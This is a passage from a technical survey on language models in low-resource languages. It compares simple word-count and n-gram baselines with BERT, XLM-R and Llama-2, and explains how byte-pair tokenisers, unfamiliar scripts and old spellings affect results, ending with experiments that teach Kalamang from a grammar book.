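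The best simple method was a linear classifier trained on word counts. It learns a weight for each word in each category, adds up the weights of the words in a text and picks the category with the highest total. Opitz used TF-IDF weighting, which scales down the counts of words that occur in many texts. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with ties broken fairly in the second column.

| | gzip, as published | gzip, corrected | BERT | Trained word counts |
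|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All training texts** | | | | |
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 82.8 | 83.8 | **88.9** |
| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 80.7 | 87.9 | **89.9** |
| Swahili news | 92.7 | 84.2 | 89.7 | **89.9** |
| English newsgroups | 68.5 | 56.3 | **86.8** | 85.3 |
| **Five texts per category** | | | | |
| Kinyarwanda news | 45.8 | 26.6 | 24.0 | **46.1** |
| Kirundi news | 54.1 | 27.7 | 38.6 | **59.6** |
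| Swahili news | 62.7 | 41.6 | 39.6 | **63.9** |

The Kinyarwanda test set has 4,254 articles, so the margin of error is about one point, and the five-point lead is well outside it. The lead also doesn't depend on how the words are weighted, because raw word counts scored 86.4%. The Swahili scores are tied. In English, which is well represented in BERT's training data, BERT was slightly ahead on newsgroup posts and six points ahead on medical abstracts (74.1% to 68.1%).

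The results with five texts per category are the clearest evidence, since a sample of about 70 articles can contain copies of only a few test articles. Politics makes up 23% of the Kinyarwanda collection, so BERT's score of 24.0% is about what a program would get by always answering "politics". A method based on word counts scored nearly twice as high using the same articles. But Opitz took the BERT scores from Jiang and colleagues instead of running the model again, and BERT might have scored higher with better settings.

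In the blog post, Jiang agrees that it was unfair to report only the best case for ties, and calls the method "overhyped". Jiang still recommends it when labels are very scarce, and says that with random tie-breaking it beats every other method in the original comparison on Kinyarwanda and Kirundi with five examples. But in Opitz's figures for Kirundi, BERT scores higher, at 38.6% against 27.7% for gzip, or 35.0% for gzip with one neighbour. Both sets of figures are averages over five random samples, and BERT's average alone has a margin of error of ten points, so it is unclear which of the two does better. Both score well below the trained word counts.

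A network with Kirundi in its pretraining data does much better. *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2022) describes *AfroXLMR*, a version of XLM-R with further pretraining on 17 African languages, including Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili. In *MasakhaNEWS* (2023), another test of news topics, AfroXLMR scored 81.6 on Kirundi after training only on Hausa labels, and 86.2 after training only on Swahili ones. BERT scored 38.6% in the gzip study, even with Kirundi labels. The two studies used different articles, but the gap is so large that the likely reason is AfroXLMR's pretraining on Kirundi. AfroXLMR did less well on Oromo and Somali, scoring only about 63 with Hausa labels, although both were among the 17 languages.

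### Irish and Scottish Gaelic folktales

BERT had no Kinyarwanda in its pretraining data. In *Evaluating and Adapting Large Language Models to Represent Folktales in Low-Resource Languages*, Meaney, Alex and Lamb (2024) instead chose models whose makers say they cover Irish, Scottish Gaelic or both. They had 4,692 folktales from the national archives of Ireland and Scotland, many from the mid-twentieth century. Software had transcribed the tales from manuscripts.

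Folklorists number folktale plots according to an international catalogue. Meaney and colleagues grouped these numbers into four types (animal tales, tales of magic, other ordinary tales, and jokes) and trained classifiers to predict the type. All 2,091 Irish tales had a number, but only 451 of the Gaelic ones did. A second task was to predict whether the storyteller was a man or a woman.

The Irish folktale study compared three models that each cover about a hundred languages (mBERT, XLM-R and LaBSE) with gaBERT, which was trained on 171 million tokens of Irish alone. The simple baseline was a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, using word counts and TF-IDF. The scores below are weighted F1 for classifying tales by type.

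| Model | As released | Longer input | More pretraining on folktales | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gaBERT | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.58 | **0.69** |
| LaBSE | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| mBERT | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| XLM-R | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The word-count model scored 0.68, and always answering "magic" scored 0.37. Only gaBERT with both adaptations beat the word-count model, and its lead of 0.01 is well within the margin of error, which is around 0.05 for a test set of about 380 tales.

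The released gaBERT model accepts only 512 tokens, and more than 1,500 of the tales are longer than that, whereas the word-count classifier used the whole tale from the start. The team replaced gaBERT's attention with an approximation that handles 4,096 tokens, and this alone closed 11 points of the 12-point gap between the two. Further pretraining on Irish and Gaelic folklore raised mBERT's score by 12 points but lowered LaBSE's by 8, so it does not reliably improve a model that does badly in a language.

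gaBERT did this well without any Scottish Gaelic in its training data. Meaney and colleagues suggest that Irish and Gaelic share many fragments of words, which would let some of the learning carry over. XLM-R and mBERT do have one or both languages in their training data, and did poorly anyway.

Predicting the storyteller's gender was a less informative test, since 83% of the storytellers were men. The word counts and the best two networks all scored 0.90, and always answering "male" scored 0.73. Meaney and colleagues write that neither XLM-R nor mBERT beat that baseline before adaptation, but in their results mBERT scored 0.81 and only XLM-R, at 0.66, fell short.

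The word-count classifier trained in seconds, while a network with the longer input took over half an hour. On the gender task, the classifier kept improving as the team added tales, but gaBERT stopped improving after about half of them. The team recommends trying a support vector machine first.

### Zero-shot prompts against a classifier with labels

All the networks so far learned from the same labels as the word-count models. In practice, people often prompt a large model instead of collecting labels. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared zero-shot prompting with a logistic regression classifier trained on all the available labels. This classifier was also linear, but instead of word counts it used text embeddings from a multilingual network with 305 million weights, so it also benefited from pretraining.

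They used eight languages, all far better covered than Kirundi: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Each language had four tasks. The classifiers judged whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral, sorted the Bible verses of Taxi1500 into six topics, and sorted commands to a voice assistant into 18 subject areas and, separately, into 60 intentions. The prompted models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and three open models with seven or eight billion weights.

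GPT-4 and one open model, Aya Expanse, beat logistic regression on the tweets. On the other three tasks, logistic regression beat all the prompted models, and its lead tended to grow with the number of categories. As in SIB-200, the labelled examples probably conveyed criteria that are hard to put into a prompt. The prompted models also lost some points for format. Vajjala and Shimangaud counted any answer with an added explanation as wrong, which affected up to 10% of the answers from some open models.

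Logistic regression's scores varied more across languages than GPT-4's. Averaged over the tasks, the gap between the best and worst languages was 29 points for logistic regression and 13 points for GPT-4. In sorting commands by subject area, logistic regression scored 90% in English and 58% in Arabic, although it was trained on the same 12,000 commands, translated, in both languages. The labelled Arabic commands could not make up for embeddings that represent Arabic badly.

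A multilingual model fine-tuned on only ten labelled examples per category beat GPT-4 by more than five points on the verses and the subject areas. The prompted models in this study are old, though. In the South Slavic tests of Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, newer models given no labels often matched or beat fine-tuned encoders.

### Predicting the next word

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, and sorting texts is a side task. A model that predicts text in a language less accurately than a simple table of counts does has learned very little of that language. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024, since revised) compared models with such tables in about 200 languages.

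The table of counts is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. If "gold" occurs 200 times in a corpus and "fish" comes next 30 times, the model gives "fish" a probability of 30/200, or 15%, after "gold". If "tax" never follows "gold", the model multiplies the overall frequency of "tax" by 0.4, so a word that makes up 0.1% of the corpus gets a probability of 0.04%. A bigram model cannot make a verb agree with its subject if another word comes between them.

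Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and the model predicted them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

The number of tokens affects this result. If another model cuts the same sentence into eight pieces and gives the whole sentence the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, though it has predicted the sentence no better. This happened in *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026), which compares single-language models for southern Indian languages with one joint model. The joint model had the lower perplexity in Telugu and Tamil. But in bits per byte, which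 divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, the single-language model was better in all four languages.

Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the probability of whole stretches of text. Using sentences from Flores-200, the translation test that SIB-200 also draws on, they measured the probability each model assigned to the second half of a sentence, given the first half. The first half gives a multilingual model a chance to identify the language.

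They also trained their own small networks, the Goldfish, for 350 languages. They trained each one on at most 1 gigabyte of text in a single language, with its own tokeniser and at most 125 million weights. They adjusted the amounts of text because some scripts need more bytes than others for the same content. Khmer, for example, takes about 3.9 times as many bytes as English.

They compared both with four large multilingual models. The table counts the languages in which the simpler model predicted the sentences better:

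| | XGLM 4.5B | XGLM 7.5B | BLOOM 7.1B | MaLA-500 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 24 of 102 | 0 of 30 | 20 of 46 | 11 of 175 |
| Goldfish | 60 of 102 | 2 of 30 | 32 of 46 | 111 of 175 |

The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights. The bigram model beat XGLM 4.5B in 24% of the languages XGLM 4.5B covers, and BLOOM in 43% of BLOOM's. It did not beat the larger XGLM in any language, but that model covers only 30 languages, most of which have plenty of text.

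XGLM 4.5B's performance depended heavily on how much text exists in a language. In the 73 languages for which Chang and colleagues could collect a full gigabyte of text, it was nearly as good as the Goldfish models and far better than the bigram model. In the other 27 languages in the comparison, it did worse on average than the bigram model.

The small models had an advantage in data. XGLM was trained on 71 gigabytes of Norwegian but only about 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, which has more speakers. BLOOM's training data contained 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language of some eight million speakers, while even the smallest Goldfish models had 5 megabytes. Chang and colleagues searched for sources in individual languages, and in 106 languages they found more text than FineWeb2 has. Their results show that billions of weights don't make up for a lack of text in a language, and that for many languages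 more text existed than XGLM and BLOOM were trained on. They don't show that a small network is better than a large one trained on the same data.

### Good grammar, poor reasoning

Better prediction also came with better grammar. MultiBLiMP tests models on pairs of sentences, one of which has a mistake in subject-verb agreement, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The Goldfish averaged 78.8% in 74 languages, where guessing would score 50%. Six multilingual models with up to 1.7 billion weights scored between 62.7% and 78.0%. The best of these, a version of Gemma 3 with a billion weights, nearly matched the Goldfish, but the Goldfish scored highest of all the models in 25 languages. The test covers only two kinds of agreement.

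A model could produce correct grammar without understanding what it wrote. When Chang and colleagues gave the best English Goldfish the words "Goldfish are", it continued with "a species of fish that are found in the sea", which is fluent but wrong because goldfish live in fresh water.

The Goldfish scored close to chance on three tests of reading comprehension and common sense. They got 28.2% on Belebele, where guessing gets 25%, and 55.1% and 52.3% on two tests where guessing gets 50%. The multilingual models of similar size did little better. Gemma 3 had the highest score on the two common-sense tests, 59.7%. Chang and colleagues think these tests may be too hard for models that have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. They also suggest that patterns of reasoning may vary less between languages than grammar does, in which case training on many languages would help mainly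 with reasoning.

Some more recent models do better than the Goldfish models on grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) uses 12,866 pairs of sentences in 33 languages to test words like "ever" and "any", which are natural in sentences like "nobody has ever left" but odd in sentences like "somebody has ever left". Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights did best, and the Gemma and Apertus families did better than the others. Versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 and 14 billion weights only matched Goldfish models trained on 100 megabytes of text.

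Even the best models have trouble with grammar in the least covered languages. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the largest versions of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 chose correctly almost 99% of the time in the languages with the most resources. In the languages with few or no resources, all six model families scored between 60% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%. Versions trained further after pretraining did worse than the purely pretrained ones, and the gap was larger in languages with fewer resources.

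## How tokenisers handle unfamiliar scripts and spellings

A language with little text in a model's training data usually also has few entries in the tokeniser's vocabulary. When a model does badly in Ottoman, the cause could be the lack of text, a tokeniser that cuts Ottoman words into useless pieces, or both. In the few experiments that change one and keep the other fixed, the tokeniser determines the result when it lacks a language's script altogether, but in most other cases the amount of text matters more.

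### Byte-pair encoding

Llama-2 and nearly all current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method from 1990s data compression. As *Data Mixture Inference* explains, BPE first splits a large sample of text into words, and no token can cross a word boundary. It then cuts the words into the smallest units, counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs, and joins the most frequent pair into a new token, which it adds to the vocabulary. It repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

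Suppose the sample consists of "the" eight times, "that" five times and "hat" four times:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | The words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | t·h·e, t·h·a·t, h·a·t |
| 1 | t + h | 13 | th·e, th·a·t, h·a·t |
| 2 | a + t | 9 | th·e, th·at, h·at |
| 3 | th + e | 8 | the, th·at, h·at |

If the software stops here, the vocabulary has seven entries: the four letters, "th", "at" and "the". To split a new word, the tokeniser applies the same joins in the order it learned them. The word "heat" becomes h·e·at, which is three tokens, while the more common "the" is one.

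If the sample also contains a single Ottoman word, each pair of its letters occurs only once or twice, so the software joins all the common English pairs first. Llama's vocabulary is limited to 32,000 entries, and its sample contained so much English and code that pairs of Arabic letters had almost no chance of getting in.

The alternative to joining characters is to give each one its own token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives the example of a text with 65 different characters, which needs a vocabulary of 65 entries and turns its first 1,000 characters into 1,000 tokens. With BPE, English needs about one token for every four characters. If the tokeniser has no joins for a script, the model has to process that script character by character, even though it gets whole words in other languages.

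Some characters do not get a token of their own. Llama's tokeniser starts from a set of characters, and the developers of such a tokeniser usually choose a set that covers about 99.95% of the characters in the sample, which leaves out the rarest ones. Llama's tokeniser represents a missing character by the bytes in which a computer stores it, a method called byte fallback. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and most Chinese characters three. XLM-R's tokeniser has no byte tokens and replaces whatever it can't represent with a single "unknown" symbol.

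### An Ottoman word in five vocabularies

Touvron and colleagues kept the first LLaMA's tokeniser for Llama-2. Meta had chosen the first LLaMA's training text with a focus on Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that Arabic, Chinese and Hindi each made up 0.0% of the tokeniser's training text.

Llama's vocabulary has fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023). It probably also has many Arabic letters, since the alphabet has only a few dozen, but few or no tokens that combine them.

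The Ottoman word for literature, *edebiyat*, has six letters in Arabic script (ادبيات): elif, dal, be, ye, elif and te. The five invented vocabularies below show the range of ways a tokeniser can handle it.

| Invented vocabulary | What the model gets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All the letters, plus joins learned from plenty of Arabic and Persian | edeb · y · at | 3 |
| All the letters, no joins | elif · dal · be · ye · elif · te | 6 |
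| All the letters except ye, with byte fallback | elif · dal · be · two bytes · elif · te | 7 |
| No Arabic letters, with byte fallback | twelve bytes | 12 |
| No Arabic letters, no byte fallback | unknown | 1 |

With the joins, the first token is useful in itself because it also occurs in *edebî*, "literary", so what a model learns from one word carries over to the other. Nothing carries over so directly with single letters. Elif occurs in a large share of all Ottoman words, so a model has to identify the word from the order of its letters. It can learn to do that, but it needs a lot of text.

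Splitting a word into bytes is worse. Five of the twelve bytes in *edebiyat* are identical because most Arabic letters begin with the same byte. The developers of the Chinese version of LLaMA point out that byte tokens also represent characters in other languages, which makes it hard for a model to learn what they mean.

The unknown symbol takes the least space, but it loses the word completely, since every word in the script comes out the same.

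### Five tokens per word

Gokceoglu and colleagues split long articles into chunks of 2,048 tokens and averaged the results. At two tokens per word, an Ottoman article of average length (1,005 words) would just fit into one chunk.

At five tokens per word, or roughly one per letter, the article has 5,025 tokens, which fill two chunks and 929 tokens of a third. A full chunk holds about 410 words, and the last holds 186. Because the average gives each chunk the same weight, a word in the last chunk counts more than twice as much as a word in the first. If the tokeniser had to use bytes throughout, at about ten tokens per word, the article would need five chunks of about 205 words or fewer.

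The number of chunks can't explain Llama-2's poor results in Ottoman, though, since it did much better on the longer Russian articles. If the tokeniser seriously hurt its performance in Ottoman, it was probably because the model had learned so little about the tokens.

### The same language in two scripts

SIB-200 includes eight languages in two scripts each, so Adelani and colleagues could change the script while keeping the sentences and labels the same. The table gives the accuracy of XLM-R and of the n-gram network, with the score for the first-named script first.

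| Language | Scripts | N-gram network | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minangkabau | Latin / Arabic | 52.7 / 52.7 | 85.4 / 38.1 |
| Standard Arabic | Arabic / Latin | 70.9 / 56.1 | 87.8 / 44.8 |
| Banjar | Latin / Arabic | 59.9 / 58.7 | 84.0 / 42.3 |
| Acehnese | Latin / Arabic | 64.4 / 60.8 | 80.2 / 48.0 |
| Tamasheq | Latin / Tifinagh | 52.8 / 52.1 | 55.1 / 26.9 |
| Kanuri | Latin / Arabic | 60.2 / 48.2 | 61.8 / 41.8 |
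| Kashmiri | Arabic / Devanagari | 65.2 / 61.5 | 77.4 / 74.4 |
| Chinese | simplified / traditional | 74.7 / 75.2 | 90.1 / 91.6 |

The choice of script changes XLM-R's score by 27 points on average and the n-gram network's by less than five. The clearest case is Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, where XLM-R gets 85% of the sentences right in Latin script and 38% in Arabic script, while the n-gram network scores the same in both.

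The n-gram network loses 15 points when Arabic is written in Latin letters. This may be because the Latin version includes short vowels that Arabic script omits, so one Arabic spelling becomes several Latin ones.

XLM-R's losses alone don't show that its tokeniser is the cause. Its training data had plenty of Indonesian and Malay, close relatives of Minangkabau, in Latin letters, so it would have had an advantage in that script with any tokeniser. Adelani and colleagues therefore also trained a version of the n-gram network on XLM-R's tokens. That network has no pretraining, so if it does worse in one script, the tokeniser is the likely reason. The network and XLM-R usually did better in the same script, but the network's gap between scripts was often smaller. The tokeniser therefore seems to cause part of the loss, and the pretraining data adds to it.

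In most of these languages, the better script was the one people use more. The tokeniser and the pretraining data both come from text people have put online, so they tend to favour the same script.

### More text or more vocabulary

Another part of the SIB-200 study gives the best evidence on which of the two matters more. Adelani and colleagues continued pretraining XLM-R on 21 gigabytes of text in 76 African languages, without changing the tokeniser. Many of these languages had less than 10 megabytes of text, so the team included English news that it had translated with NLLB.

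This did nothing for the languages whose scripts XLM-R's tokeniser lacked. The team then trained a new tokeniser on N'Ko and on two Berber languages in Tifinagh script, Tamazight and Tamasheq. They added its 20,000 most useful entries to XLM-R's vocabulary and continued the pretraining from XLM-R again. The scores are accuracies on SIB-200's topics:

| Language (script) | XLM-R | More text | More text and vocabulary | N-gram network |
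|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda (Latin) | 48.0 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 68.8 |
| Ewe (Latin) | 56.4 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 71.5 |
| Luo (Latin) | 60.0 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 62.3 |
| Tamazight (Tifinagh) | 23.9 | 26.7 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Tamasheq (Tifinagh) | 26.9 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 52.1 |
| N'Ko (N'Ko) | 23.2 | 22.0 | 40.5 | 70.3 |

In Kinyarwanda, the extra text raised the score by almost 39 points with the tokeniser unchanged. XLM-R's vocabulary contains no tokens chosen for Kinyarwanda and probably cuts many of its words into odd pieces, but the model learned to use the pieces once it had enough text. This strongly supports the view that unequal training data is the bigger problem. It applies to every language in the table with a Latin alphabet, all of which went from scoring below the n-gram network to scoring above it.

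Without tokens for the N'Ko script, XLM-R receives a sentence in N'Ko as little more than a row of identical unknown symbols, and it can't learn anything from training on more of them. Adding N'Ko tokens to its vocabulary raised the score by more than 18 points with nearly the same training text.

Even so, the n-gram network stayed ahead in all three languages with missing scripts, by 30 points in N'Ko. A new entry starts with no learned meaning, and these languages had very little text for the model to learn from. Results in Santali, which has its own script, suggest that a network can do better if its developers include the script and enough text from the start. XLM-R learned almost nothing in Santali. IndicBERTv2, a model for Indian languages that covers Santali, has about half as many weights as XLM-R but scores 65.5%, compared with 55.6% for the n-gram network. IndicBERTv2 and XLM-R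 differ in both tokeniser and training text, so it is unclear which difference helped more.

The larger vocabulary did little harm to performance in the other languages. The average for the 47 entries in Latin script fell from 76.5% to 75.6%, which is too small a change to mean much with 204 test sentences per language.

Llama-2's handling of Ottoman falls somewhere between XLM-R's handling of Kinyarwanda and its handling of N'Ko. Byte fallback lets Llama-2 represent every letter, so more Ottoman text would have helped. But its tokeniser had almost no merges for Arabic script, whereas XLM-R's was built for languages that included Arabic, Persian and Urdu. Llama-2 would therefore probably have needed more text than XLM-R to reach the same level.

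### Old spellings in a familiar script

Spelling can cause similar trouble even when the tokeniser covers every letter. In *RuznamceNER*, which presents a collection of Ottoman registers for testing name-finding software, Bilgin Tasdemir, Gürer and Ozates list inconsistent spelling, spelling variants and archaic vocabulary among the reasons models trained on modern text are less effective. Ottoman combines these problems with a rare script, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

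Italian and Russian make the causes easier to separate. For the 2026 conference paper *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, Levchenko collected 732 sentences from five Italian books published between 1610 and 1689. Early printers used the long s (ſ), which looks like an f, in many places where modern Italian has an ordinary s. Levchenko had GPT-5-mini rewrite each sentence in modern Italian and checked the results by hand. The comparison also included 374 sentences from eighteenth-century Russian books and sentences from the 1840–42 edition of Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*, which is widely available online.

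Levchenko counted tokens with the tokeniser used by GPT-4o and GPT-5 and measured perplexity with a small Qwen 2.5 model. A perplexity ratio of 2 means the old version had twice the perplexity of the modern one.

| Text | Extra tokens in the old version | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Italian books, 1610–1689 | 27.5% | 2.42 |
| Russian books, 18th century | 36.3% | 1.25 |
| *I promessi sposi*, 1840–42 | 0% | 1.70 |

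The extra tokens have different causes in Russian and Italian. Russian books of that time used letters that are now obsolete, such as yat (ѣ), and the tokeniser breaks these into bytes. In Italian, the long s has its own token, but the tokeniser learned hardly any longer tokens that contain it, so words with a long s are split into short pieces. Replacing the long s with an ordinary s removed about 79% of the extra Italian tokens. Standardising the use of u and v, which early printers treated as one letter, removed less than 1%.

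The old Russian texts had more broken-up words than the Italian ones but were no harder for the model, so broken-up words were not what made old texts hard. The five Italian books needed 26% to 30% extra tokens, but their perplexity ratios ranged from 1.81 to 3.22. The easiest was published in 1689 and the hardest, an academic preface full of abbreviations and short fragments, in 1687. Levchenko concludes that vocabulary, syntax and genre matter more than spelling, and that token count is a poor guide to how well a model handles a text.

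Levchenko's argument is weaker where it explains why perplexity rose from 174.8 to 194.0 in the hardest book after a replacement that changed only the long s and left the old words and grammar alone. The explanation is that a text with modern letters and old words matches neither the old texts nor the new ones that the model has learned from. But the model almost certainly predicted the cleaned-up text better. Perplexity depends on how many tokens a text has, and the replacement cut the book from 5,288 tokens to around 4,400, judging by the published counts. If the model had given the whole text the same probability as before, its perplexity would have risen to about 500. This estimate is rough, since the token counts and the perplexities come from different tokenisers and the perplexities are averages over sentences, but 194 is far below 500.

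The same effect makes the perplexity ratios for the old Italian and Russian books too low. Both sets of books have roughly similar amounts of extra tokens, so Italian is still the harder of the two and the main conclusion holds.

Levchenko compared three models' embeddings of each old sentence and its modern version. For the Italian books, the average similarity was between 0.85 and 0.94, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for randomly paired sentences. The highest value came from the Qwen model that predicted the texts so poorly. Classifiers use representations like these, so a model may be able to sort old texts by topic even if it could not write them. This is encouraging for Italian, where most of the vocabulary is still in use. It is weaker evidence for Ottoman, which is much further from anything in Llama-2's training data.

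The other result is that putting a line such as "The following is an Italian text from the seventeenth century" before each sentence cut the perplexity by 58% on average in Italian and by 17% in Russian. Part of the drop may be unrelated to the date. The model had to predict every sentence without context, and the opening words of an isolated sentence are hard to predict, so any Italian text in front of it might have helped.

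The periodicals all date from before the spelling reform of 1918, which abolished yat and several other letters. If the digitised articles kept the old letters, Llama-2's tokeniser broke up many Russian words as well, yet the model still did well on most of the Russian tasks.

### Larger vocabularies

Newer tokenisers cover far more languages than Llama-2's. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokeniser was in languages other than English, including 1.6% in Arabic, compared with 3% non-English text for GPT-3.5's. It estimates that Mistral NeMo's was 47% non-English, including 4.8% Arabic. Llama 3's tokeniser has the 100,000 joins of GPT-3.5's and another 27,744 learned mostly from non-English text and code. Pieces of Arabic-script words are among the first of these additions. These models probably cut *edebiyat* into fewer pieces than Llama-2 does.

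How well a tokeniser handles old spellings depends on the languages and spellings in the sample it was built from, as well as on its number of entries. In Levchenko's tests, Qwen 2.5's tokeniser, which has about 152,000 entries, needed 7,892 tokens for the old Russian sentences, while OpenAI's, which has about 200,000, needed 8,234. These counts were 25% higher than for modern Russian with Qwen's tokeniser and 36% higher with OpenAI's.

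Developers can also enlarge the vocabulary of a finished model. For the Chinese version of LLaMA in 2023, its developers trained a tokeniser with 20,000 entries on Chinese text and merged it into the original. About 2,000 of those entries were already there, so the total rose from 32,000 to 49,953. In the 7-billion-weight model, each of the 17,953 added entries needs one row of 4,096 weights for reading the token and another for predicting it. These rows add about 147 million weights, which are not useful until the model has trained on a lot of Chinese text. Enough text exists for Chinese, but N'Ko had under 10 megabytes, which may be why adding 20,000 entries only partly helped.

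### Bytes instead of tokens

A model that works directly on bytes needs no vocabulary beyond the 256 possible byte values, so it can represent any script. However, its input is longer. An Ottoman article of 1,005 words, with five two-byte letters per word and a space after each, is about 11,000 bytes long, more than twice its length at five tokens per word. Bytes are also the least informative units, so the model needs more text to learn what they spell.

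Tokenisers can also cause errors when a model writes text. The letter elif consists of two bytes, and a model that produces one byte at a time can stop after the first or follow it with a byte that cannot come second. The result is not a valid character, so the reader sees a placeholder symbol. According to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025), this risk is unavoidable with tokenisers that work on bytes, including ordinary BPE tokenisers that start from bytes. A tokeniser with byte fallback runs the same risk whenever it falls back to bytes. The risk does not affect sorting articles, because the model only has to choose a label.

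### Romanisation

Another option is to change the text, and for Ottoman the obvious change is to transcribe it into Latin letters. In the SIB-200 results, the effect of romanisation depends heavily on what the Latin version resembles. XLM-R scores 47 points higher on Minangkabau in Latin letters than in Arabic letters, because the Latin version looks like Indonesian and Malay. It scores 43 points lower on Standard Arabic when the text is romanised, because it learned Arabic in Arabic letters. GPT-4 loses only 16 points on romanised Arabic, perhaps because its training data contained more romanised Arabic.

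Ottoman Turkish transcribed into Latin letters looks like modern Turkish. *Edebiyat* is still the Turkish word for literature, so it would be familiar to a model trained on a lot of Turkish, though words that the language reform replaced would still be rare. XLM-R, which scores 90% on Turkish in SIB-200, would probably gain a good deal from transcription. Llama-2 was trained on so little Turkish that it would gain mainly because articles would take fewer tokens, and those tokens would at least have appeared in its training data for other languages.

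Transcribing Ottoman also requires a person or program that can already read it. The script leaves out many vowels and uses one letter for both k and g, so the four letters كورك can stand for *kürk* (fur), *kürek* (shovel) or *körük* (bellows). Software has to choose between them from the context, so it needs to have learned some Ottoman.

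## Teaching a model an unseen language by prompt or further training

A model can learn some of a language that was missing from its pretraining data. A user can put a grammar, a dictionary or translated sentences into the prompt, or a developer can train the model further on plain text in the language or on labelled examples of a task. These prompts help most with languages the model barely knows, mainly by supplying words. Training on plain text helps far more where enough of it exists.

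### A grammar book in the prompt

Kalamang, spoken in two villages on an island off West Papua, is practically absent from the web, so a model could hardly have learned it in pretraining. But linguists have documented it unusually well, with a 500-page grammar, a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions and over 3,000 sentences with English translations. In the 2024 benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues put the grammar into the prompts of large models and had them translate between Kalamang and English. They concluded that a model can learn to translate a language this way.

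In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible. About 18% of the book's words are in example sentences and word pairs with English translations, and the rest explain the grammar. The team gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts up to a million tokens. They also combined the benchmark's two sets of 50 short, easy sentences into one test of 100.

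They scored the translations with chrF++, which compares runs of characters and words in a translation with those in a reference translation. Identical texts score 100, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

| Material in the prompt | Words in the material | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
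| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | **34.7** |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | **38.9** | 33.4 |

Removing the examples from the book lowered translation scores by 12 points into Kalamang and 7 into English. Removing the explanations lowered them by less than 4 points into Kalamang and not at all into English. An 800-word prompt of well-chosen examples from the book worked better than the entire book for translating into Kalamang.

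Aycock and colleagues attribute the small benefit of the explanations to vocabulary, since these passages also contain Kalamang words. Across their prompts, the score rose steadily with the share of the test's words that the prompt contained, and the prompts with explanations scored no higher than this trend predicts. This is good evidence that words matter most, but it doesn't prove that the explanations are useless, because adding them always added vocabulary too, and the test used only 100 sentences and one long-context model from 2024.

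The team repeated the experiment in Guarani and Nepali, two languages Gemini had already learned fairly well, using about 1,000 test sentences for each. In Guarani, the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2 for translation into the language and from 41.3 to 38.7 for translation out of it. In Nepali, it changed the scores very little.

Gemini also still translated Kalamang poorly. Its best score from Kalamang into English was 46.6, using the examples, the word list and 400 extra sentences. It scored 65.2 on harder sentences from Nepali into English without any help.

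The book's 1,200 or so example sentences were also enough to fine-tune NLLB, Meta's much smaller translation model, in an hour on one graphics card. NLLB then scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, level with Gemini when it was given the whole book, but six points lower than Gemini when translating into English.

Aycock and colleagues think grammar can still help with tasks directly about grammar. They had Gemini label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function. Given the book's examples, it labeled 45.4% of the parts correctly. Adding a long list of grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order, raised this to 46.1%, but the test had only 447 words, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

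Later projects use larger books and more languages. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) uses a 373-page grammar of Kanuri, which takes up more than 300,000 tokens. The researchers scanned and corrected the book themselves, so no model could have been trained on their digital copy. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) trains a model to use prompts containing dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar excerpts. Its test languages include Dinka, Wolof and Guarani, which have no relatives in the training set.

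### Hints in the prompt against labelled examples

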